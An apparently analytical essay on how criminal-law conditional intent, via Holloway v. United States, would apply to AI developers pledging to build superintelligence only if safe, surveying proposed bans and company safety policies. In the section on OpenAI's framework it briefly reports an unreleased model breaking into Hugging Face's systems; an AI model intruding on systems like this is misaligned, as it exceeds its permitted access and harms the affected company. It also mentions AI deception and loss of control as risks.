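# Conditional intent and developers who would build superintelligence only if it proved safe

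## Proposed bans on superintelligence and why a developer's purpose would matter

In criminal law, conditional intent is a present intention to do something if, or only if, some condition holds. For example, a burglar may plan to hit the householder only if the householder wakes up. Whether conditional intent meets a criminal statute's intent requirement is an old question. The leading American answer is Holloway v. United States (1999), in which the Supreme Court held that a plan to use a gun only on drivers who resisted a carjacking was sufficient. The question may soon matter for artificial intelligence, because legislators and campaigners in the United States and Britain have proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds human cognitive performance across most or all domains.

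Suppose a company trains stronger AI systems every year. Its managers have said in public that they will build superintelligence only if it proves safe (their "safety condition"), and they mean it. A legislature then bans the development of superintelligence, the company continues its research, and prosecutors charge it with breaking the ban. The company's lawyers argue that nobody there ever intended to build an unsafe superintelligence, and that the company has not formed an intention to build one at all because tests have not yet shown that a safe one is possible. The prosecutors respond that intending to build superintelligence if it proves safe still counts as intending to build it.

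No court, statute or article appears to have decided between them, so any answer has to be inferred from how the law treats conditional plans elsewhere and from the wording of the ban. The company is imaginary, but Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all made similar promises to halt or pause in some circumstances. The sponsors of the American ban quote those promises against the companies in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

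The proposals differ in what would end the ban. This matters to a developer with a safety condition because a permanent ban would prohibit even a safe superintelligence. A ban that lasts until scientists agree, or until development can proceed safely, already includes a safety condition, though it may differ from the developer's.

### Bans with no end date

Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from the day of the announcement, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that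 someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The definition seems to have narrowed before the bill reached Congress. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the introduced text as covering systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to destroy or disempower humanity. The Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), likewise uses "exceeds" without "match". If these paraphrases are accurate, a system that only equals human performance across domains would have been illegal under the first version but probably not under the second, unless it could also destroy or disempower humanity.

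A separate part of the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Stan gives the threshold as 10^25 or more arithmetic operations in training. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. On these descriptions, a developer's long-term aims hardly matter to the pause, because a training run of 10^25 operations would breach it whatever the model is for.

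Casar also pointed reporters to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is much weaker than a ban. If Casar's account is right, a developer could break the law long before it built superintelligence, and arguments about what it intended to build later would matter less.

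Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Entities would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors would apply both penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and pauses, so an unfinished effort could be enough. Their summary doesn't include a mental-state word such as "knowingly", "intentionally" or "recklessly", but short summaries often omit such words, so this is weak evidence that the bill itself has none.

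The bill has not become law. The Associated Press described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The British counterpart is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the extinction risk from AI, drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it to Parliament on 8 September 2026. It has no end date either. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines the forbidden system as an AI able to cause serious damage to national security because it can neutralise or get round the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. The definition makes no comparison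 with human intelligence.

The draft is much more explicit than the American summary about states of mind. A person commits the main offence by intentionally engaging in "activities designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" such a system, or by engaging in activities "with reckless disregard to the risk" of developing one. The intentional version covers a lot of ordinary research, because the draft's definition of work designed to facilitate superintelligence includes work on automating AI research and work designed to materially improve any of several "precursor skills" (among them cyberattack, manipulating people and acquiring money).

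ControlAI evidently drafted its proposal with safety-minded developers in mind. A defendant charged with the intentional offence cannot avoid conviction by showing that the work was meant to produce benefits, or that it followed self-regulatory commitments to limit the risk. A public promise to build superintelligence only if it is safe looks very much like such a commitment. For the reckless offence, the court must consider any extra precautions the developer took, but it gives no credit for precautions designed to manage a superintelligence's risks instead of preventing its development. Heavy spending on controlling a future superintelligence would therefore not help a developer's defence, though it might help at sentencing, where the court would have to consider any steps taken to prevent, limit or mitigate the risk.

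The maximum penalty is life imprisonment for an individual and, for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Individuals who take part in another's offence have a defence if they show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer at a firm that advertises superintelligence as its goal would struggle to show that they could not reasonably have known.

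Sobel's proposal is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. On the day Sobel presented it, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not back the bill, though ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Sobel says more than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding regulation, which is a looser demand than this bill.

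### Bans that last until a condition comes true

The best-known call for a conditional ban is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition that lasts until scientists broadly agree that development will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Browne put the number of prominent signatories at over 800 and argued that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of states.

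Both conditions lie outside any developer's control. Good results from a company's own tests would satisfy neither, and even unanimous agreement among scientists would not be enough if the public remained opposed. The Statement is a public appeal with no legal force or penalties, and it appoints no one to determine when consensus has been reached. A legislature that adopted its wording would have to supply all of these.

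An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which quotes the Statement in its findings, shows one way to supply the last part. It would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress enacts a list of protections and expressly ends the moratorium. Under a clause like that, nobody has to guess whether the condition has been met. It is a little surprising that Sanders quoted a conditional ban with approval in March and then proposed a permanent one in September. The change matters to developers who say they are willing to wait.

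*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The institute is a non-profit long known for its pessimism about controlling superintelligence. The treaty would ban the development of superintelligence, potentially for decades, until the world has developed and put in place proper mitigations and development can proceed safely. Ending the ban would not require public support.

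Most of the treaty's rules set numerical limits on computing. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit ten times stricter than the American pause. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, already exceeds it. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, for which numerical limits are not enough. A treaty binds states, so a developer would face charges only under the domestic laws that states passed to carry it out. No state has adopted the proposal, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist.

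### The act, the state of mind and the attempt

A criminal offence normally has an act element, which is what the defendant did, and a mental element, which is the defendant's state of mind while doing it. Someone who takes another person's umbrella is a thief if they know whose it is and mean to keep it, but merely careless if they think it is their own.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, grades mental states from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. People act with purpose when they consciously aim at a result, and recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. Some offences require no mental element for some or all of what the defendant did, which lawyers call strict liability.

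Specific intent is an aim that the prosecution must prove in addition to the act, whether or not the defendant achieves it. The standard example is burglary. Someone who breaks into a house to steal is a burglar, even if there is nothing worth taking, while someone who breaks in to get out of the snow is a trespasser. Similarly, "assault with intent to kill" doesn't require that the victim die. The equivalent for AI would be training a system with intent to develop superintelligence. The act would be the training, which is easy to find, and the aim would be superintelligence, which may never be achieved.

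In English law, a person commits the crime of attempt by doing something "more than merely preparatory" with intent to commit the full offence. American courts mostly require a "substantial step" and the same kind of intent. The intent requirement can be stricter for an attempt than for the completed crime. In England, a person who means only to cause serious injury is guilty of murder if the victim dies, but attempted murder requires an intent to kill.

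A court applying the Sanders and Casar bill would find it hard to avoid considering a developer's purpose, whichever way it read "develop". If the word means bringing superintelligence into existence, no one has committed the full offence until superintelligence exists. Any earlier prosecution would have to be for an attempt, and the prosecution would have to show that the developer intended to get there. If "develop" instead covers the work along the way, as when a drug company is developing a vaccine, the full offence could come much earlier. But a court would still have to ask what the work was for, since experiments count as vaccine development rather than some other kind of biology largely because of their aim. No court has interpreted the bill, so this is an inference from general principles.

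### Why a ban might turn on purpose

Police can enforce a ban on heroin by seizing the drug and having a laboratory identify it. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and a ban is meant to keep it from ever existing, so prosecutors cannot count on having the system itself as evidence. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer's essay about bans on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI), gives the extreme case. If the law defines the forbidden system as whatever causes human extinction, nobody will be left to enforce it once a system meets the definition. The law therefore has to prohibit some conduct that comes before superintelligence exists.

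But much of the earlier conduct is lawful and useful. A large training run may produce a better coding assistant, a step towards superintelligence, or both. The British draft treats skill at breaking into computer systems as a precursor skill, but companies also want that skill for testing their own defences. Casar told reporters that the American bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Criminal law has an established way of handling such dual uses, which is to make the offence depend on the person's purpose. Anyone may own a crowbar, but in many places carrying one in order to break into a house is an offence. A ban on superintelligence could likewise make a prohibited purpose, such as intending to develop superintelligence, an element of the offence.

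Purpose is hard to define. The blog post *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) lists the difficulty of defining "trying to write an AGI" among the problems for any ban. The lawyer's essay, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, draws on product liability and export controls to call for strict liability once a developer reaches clearly defined precursor states, regardless of intent.

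A limit on training operations has much to recommend it, because it can be applied without establishing a developer's intent, and a developer could not avoid it by promising to build superintelligence only if it proved safe. But the limit is probably not enough for a ban on its own. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous capabilities, and they expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at any fixed scale more capable over time. They therefore add restrictions on research, which require someone to decide which research advances towards superintelligence.

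Strict liability is also hard to reconcile with prison terms of 20 years. When a statute creates a serious federal offence without specifying a mental element, American courts usually require one anyway, as the Supreme Court did for unregistered machine guns in Staples v. United States (1994). But they often require only knowledge of the relevant facts, which is a lower standard than purpose, so a developer could not automatically rely on its aims as a defence under such a statute.

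### Three developers

Developer A is working towards superintelligence now. It will finish the job only if its own tests show that the result is safe.

Developer B would like to build superintelligence one day but has not started working on it. It will start only once the conditions for lifting the ban are met.

Developer C builds strong AI systems and knows they could turn out to be steps towards superintelligence. It has not decided whether to build superintelligence.

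Developer A is the company in the courtroom, and a conditional ban does not obviously help it, because passing its own tests would not establish scientific consensus or public support. The ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence would lift under the same conditions Developer B is waiting for, but the American and British bills set no such conditions, so under either of them Developer B could only hope for repeal. A charge of attempt against Developer C would be hard to prove because it has no settled aim. The British bill could still cover Developer C, either through the offence of reckless disregard or because it set out to improve one of the listed precursor skills.

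## What developers have said they would build, and on what conditions

Most large AI developers have publicly attached conditions to their plans, but the conditions differ in logical form. The difference matters most while nobody knows whether superintelligence can be made safe, as is the case now. A developer that will build it only if it is safe has to hold back until there is good evidence of safety, while one that will carry on unless the work proves dangerous can keep going until there is good evidence of danger. Some developers make slowing down depend on what their rivals do, and some describe their product as safe superintelligence without saying what they will do if they can't make it safe.

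### "Only if it is safe"

Few developers have explicitly said that they would build superintelligence only if it proved safe. OpenAI came close in its November 2025 post *AI progress and recommendations*, writing that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them. That statement covers only deployment, so a company could follow it and still train a superintelligence, run it on its own computers and study it.

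Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its safety policy, also sets a condition on development. The highest of its three risk levels is "critical", and Meta will proceed with developing a critical model "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". A model is critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophes on Meta's list, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. It is also critical if releasing it would uniquely enable such a catastrophe and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level.

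The promise that Sanders and Casar quote against Meta comes from version 1.1 of this policy, published in 2025. In that version, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated, we will stop development". The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes the words "stop development" and fairly summarizes the rest, saying that the promise applies when the technology exceeds the company's ability to operate safely and safeguards are missing. In version 2, Meta changed the end of the sentence. It now promises to "implement the measures outlined in Table 1", and the table's entry for critical models is headed "Develop with Mitigations".

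Meta has dropped the plain promise to stop, but it is less clear that the policy became weaker overall. Version 1.1 required a halt once mitigation had failed, while version 2 requires Meta to complete its risk assessments and validate its safeguards before development continues. As written, the newer rule is more demanding when there is little evidence. Version 2 also added loss of control to the list of catastrophes. Its standard of "acceptable levels" is vague, though elsewhere in the document Meta requires safeguards to bring the risk down to "moderate or lower", which is firmer. In the introduction, Meta explains revisions only in general terms, as part of continually refining its risk management.

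### Carrying on unless a model crosses a danger threshold

Under most published safety policies, a company lists dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them, and promises to act if a model has one. Until then it continues as normal, without having to prove that its models are safe. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, compares twelve companies' policies and lists commitments to stop deploying a model among their common elements.

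OpenAI's version is the *Preparedness Framework*. The first edition, from December 2023, allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after mitigation, on a scale whose top level was "critical". The second edition, from April 2025, contains the phrase that Sanders and Casar quote, "halt further development". The halt applies to a model that reaches the Critical level, and lasts only until OpenAI has specified what safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can therefore end the halt by writing the standard and meeting it. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

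In the 2025 edition, OpenAI also reserved the right to change its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected system would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. To make such a change, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that relaxing its own requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the edition as a whole as a tightening, with "stronger requirements" for what counts as minimising a risk.

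In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework's first real test came on 7 August, when OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A different unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

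The pause was real, and OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays". But it was narrower than "halt further development" suggests. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the new security rules, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing model development once a model reached the threshold. OpenAI held that the evidence was preliminary and that Astra "may" have reached the threshold. The framework does not seem to cover cases where this is uncertain.

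OpenAI then began changing the policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to models "approaching or reaching" the critical thresholds. OpenAI said it needed an approach that extends beyond the existing framework and applies safeguards throughout training. Two weeks later, Sanders and Casar said in their press release that none of the three companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up their words. That claim is hard to accept as it stands, given what OpenAI had just announced, although a critic could reasonably reply that two weeks is a very short pause.

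Google DeepMind and Microsoft have made similar promises. In May 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before the right mitigations were ready, it would either put further deployment or development on hold or introduce additional protocols. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it weakened this to a response that "may involve" a hold. Microsoft promised more firmly in its Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until mitigation methods catch up.

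### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy ranked models by AI Safety Level (ASL) and set out the precautions needed at each level. In a passage quoted in the Sanders press release, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. Read literally, "and/or" would let the company keep training and only delay a release, but Anthropic also wrote, in a sentence quoted by PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

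The October 2024 version kept the promise and put it in "only if" form. Anthropic's changelog describes a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Some of the surrounding rules became looser. A model's ability to copy itself and survive independently had been a threshold for stronger safeguards, but became a "checkpoint" that triggered more testing. Anthropic said this was because the capabilities it originally had in mind would not need the stronger safeguards. Full evaluations could now be six months apart instead of three, because the shorter interval had rushed the teams doing them. Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March Anthropic added a threshold for weapons development and split its threshold for AI research into two levels. In May it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to protect against.

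On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of the two AI research thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic 2026, log of policy versions). Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which contains no general promise to pause. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had confirmed it would no longer abide by the commitment, and had cited increased competition and the lack of effective regulation.

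Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while others continue without strong precautions, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to advance the public benefit. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It now publishes two lists, one of measures it will take whatever its rivals do, and another of stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

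The argument is a serious one, but it was available in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise and already had competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the employee who led the rewrite responds that the old policy had always said Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise to pause unilaterally, "and Anthropic is responsible for that". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start, and called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. Most people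 do seem to have read the old policy as the commenter did, though the employee seems right that its text allowed for revisions.

After readers questioned the new text, Anthropic published version 3.1 in April 2026, clarifying that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. Any company has that freedom without writing it down. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 followed in April and May, with changes to outside review and to the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

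### Slowing down if others do

Version 3.0 retained two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could make AI progress twice as fast as it was between 2018 and 2024.

Anthropic has promised to delay development and deployment if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it has promised to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It has not promised to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

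Anthropic stated the "if others do" position most directly in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing and building their own successors). The essay argues that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that a credible pause would require ways for developers to verify that the others had stopped. If those methods existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is more a prediction than a promise, and both conditions are outside the company's control. Anthropic acknowledged that it could pause alone immediately, but thought this would achieve much less because it would mainly change which company was in front.

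Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised. In July, staff at several AI companies took a position similar to Anthropic's in an open letter, calling for a verifiable slowdown that would bind every company at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework contains a milder form of the same idea. The company describes some of the mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, and warns that Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

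In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, but specified that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, but the other two steps require others to cooperate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, also had the impression that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own beyond giving evaluators access.

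### After Anthropic met its own threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended that prospectus to announce that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the decision on how fast its research was moving overall and on "what we expect from future models", not on observations of its current ones. In an earlier amendment, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published its safety assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged that it had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

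Under the 2023 and 2024 policies, the company would have had to pause if it reached a threshold without the matching safeguards. Under version 3.0, the company's own commitments at this threshold are ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, and published risk reports with outside review. It must delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors.

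Anthropic did delay the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, when he also published a second essay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision, and described it as a voluntary step to meet a higher standard.

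Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In a proposal for legislation, Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. If six generations of models separated the take-off of self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to twelve weeks. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step, and Anthropic may lengthen it. Still, it means Anthropic is willing to slow down a little without waiting for its rivals, which Mowshowitz had not expected a month earlier.

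*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also contains the closest thing to a safety condition in Anthropic's recent statements. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and building AI safely is possible. He adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This most naturally refers to the belief that AI can be built safely. On that reading, Anthropic would stop only if it concluded that safe development is impossible, and not merely because it was uncertain. The essay gives no test or threshold for stopping.

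### Safety as part of the goal

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their founding statement gave the company "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety always stayed ahead.

The last part resembles a condition, because it implies that capabilities should wait if safety falls behind. But the founders did not say how they would tell whether safety had fallen behind, or what the company would do if safety turned out to be unachievable. They would consider an unsafe superintelligence a failed product, but setting out to build a safe one is not a promise to build none if it cannot be made safe.

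In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that it was working towards "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays within limits and always works in the service of people. The next month he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that had the potential to run away from it. Meta's policy opens with the goal "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone" and adds that this will require reliable, robust and secure systems. It is not obvious that either company uses "superintelligence" in the same sense as the proposed bans. Suleyman's version emphasises systems for particular fields such as medicine, and Meta's is an assistant that helps individuals pursue their own aims.

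### How the statements compare with Developers A, B and C

Several real companies resemble Developer A, which is working towards superintelligence now and will finish it only if its own tests show it safe. Microsoft is probably the closest, if its "humanist superintelligence" counts as superintelligence. It has announced that goal, is working towards it and has said it is willing to stop. Meta is similar, with the same doubt about its goal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote in January 2025 that the company was turning its aim towards superintelligence, and under OpenAI's framework, further work on the most dangerous models depends on safeguards that the company itself specifies. Safe Superintelligence Inc. has the same aim as Developer A and is already working towards it, but it has never said that it would leave the job unfinished.

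Google DeepMind's framework puts the company closer to Developer C, which builds strong systems and has not decided whether to build superintelligence. The framework sets out responses to dangerous capabilities but contains no decision about superintelligence. Anthropic falls between A and C. In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", which sounds undecided, and the November essay proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan.

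None of the six companies resembles Developer B, which will not start building until the conditions for lifting a ban are met. Anthropic's "if others do" statements come closest, since they also depend on events outside the company. But Anthropic is already building, and those events would lead it to slow down.

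## Holloway v. United States: how a conditional intent came to count

Developer A and companies like it are working towards superintelligence but will finish it only if it proves safe. The Supreme Court's leading case on such conditional plans is Holloway v. United States. Francois Holloway was a carjacker whose accomplice was ready to shoot any driver who resisted, though he never had to. Seven of the nine justices held that this could count as acting "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". Their reasoning only partly fits a developer, because the carjackers hoped they wouldn't have to shoot anyone, while Developer A hopes to build superintelligence.

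### Three cars in two days

The thefts began with Teddy Arnold, who in September 1994 enlisted his son, Vernon Lennon, to supply a chop shop in Queens, New York, with stolen cars to dismantle. Lennon brought in Holloway and one other man, and the three agreed to use a gun. The government's brief to the Supreme Court, *Holloway v. U.S.*, by Waxman, Robinson and colleagues, describes the three carjackings that followed. On 14 October Lennon and Holloway followed a Nissan until its driver, 69-year-old Stanley Metzger, parked across from his home. Lennon pointed a revolver at Metzger, who gave him the house keys, and then the car keys after Lennon said he was going to shoot. The next day they took a Toyota from Donna DiFranco, who first had to turn off the alarm and unlock the steering wheel, and a Mercedes from Ruben Rodriguez. When Rodriguez hesitated, Holloway punched him in the face. Nobody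 fired the gun, and Holloway never carried it.

Lennon pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution. He said the plan was to steal the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him "a hard time".

Congress had made carjacking a federal crime in 1992, but only for people who had a firearm. In 1994, shortly before the thefts, it replaced the firearm requirement with the words about intent and added the death penalty for carjackings in which someone died. Supporters wanted to reach carjackers who used knives or pipes, so they thought they were widening the law. Read literally, the new words seemed to narrow it, since few people who want a car also want to hurt its driver. Congress left no record of why it chose that wording.

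The trial judge told the jury that using a gun merely to frighten a driver was not enough to convict. Over the defence's objection, he added that a person may intend to do something "only if a certain event occurs", and that the jury could convict if Holloway had intended to kill or seriously harm any driver who refused to hand over a car. Holloway's lawyer argued that the prosecution hadn't proved intent to hurt anyone, but the jury convicted. Holloway got 151 months for each carjacking, to be served concurrently, and a further 45 years on three firearms counts.

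In 1997 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld the convictions, with one judge dissenting. It reasoned that when a carjacker has decided to kill a driver who resists, the death is "fully contemplated and planned for" rather than merely foreseen. A year earlier, in United States v. Randolph, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had ruled the opposite way, writing that a "mere conditional intent" to harm a driver who resists did not satisfy the statute. Three other appeals courts had also disagreed with the Ninth Circuit, and the Supreme Court took Holloway's case to settle the question.

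### Why the majority counted the plan to shoot

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Holloway aka Ali v. United States* on 2 March 1999. According to the official summary, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the opinion and six justices joined it. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented.

In *Holloway v. United States*, Stevens (1999) began by reading the words about intent as describing the robber's state of mind at the moment he demands or takes the car. A man who points a gun at a driver, having decided to fire if the driver refuses, has the forbidden intent at that moment, even if the driver then hands over the keys. Stevens thought Holloway's reading would turn a requirement about the robber's state of mind into a requirement for a further act, an attempt to harm the driver.

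In Developer A's case, a court would therefore look at the company's plans during the work that prosecutors had charged, such as a particular training run. If the tests failed a year later and the company gave up, that would not cancel any intent it had during the run.

Holloway's lawyers argued that if Congress had wanted to cover a plan like Lennon's, it would have added the words "if necessary". Stevens replied that those words alone would have excluded a carjacker who meant to shoot even a cooperative driver, so Congress would have had to add more. Since the statute mentions neither conditional nor unconditional intent, he read it as covering both. He assumed that the word "intent" by itself is broad enough to include a conditional plan, which Scalia disputed.

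The argument from purpose is stronger. Hardly any carjacker wants to shoot a driver who has handed over the keys, so the narrow reading would have left most carjackings outside the carjacking law. In the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, *Francois Holloway, aka Abdu Ali, Petitioner v. United States* (1998), one justice told Holloway's lawyer, Kevin Keating, that his reading would reduce the statute to "screwballs, not carjackers". A prosecutor could make the same argument about a ban on superintelligence. Several leading developers have attached safety conditions to their most advanced work, so a ban that exempted everyone with such a condition might miss most of the companies it was meant to cover.

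Finally, Stevens presumed that Congress knew of earlier cases in which several state courts had accepted a conditional plan as specific intent. The leading case was People v. Connors (1912). Two steamfitters' unions were competing for members in Chicago, and men from one union walked into an unfinished ice plant with pistols. They ordered workers from the other union to take off their overalls, stop work and get cards from the gunmen's union, and they threatened to shoot anyone who refused. The workers began taking off their overalls, and nobody fired. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld convictions for assault with intent to murder. It approved an instruction that the jury could find a specific intent to kill even if the gunmen had meant to kill only a worker who disobeyed.

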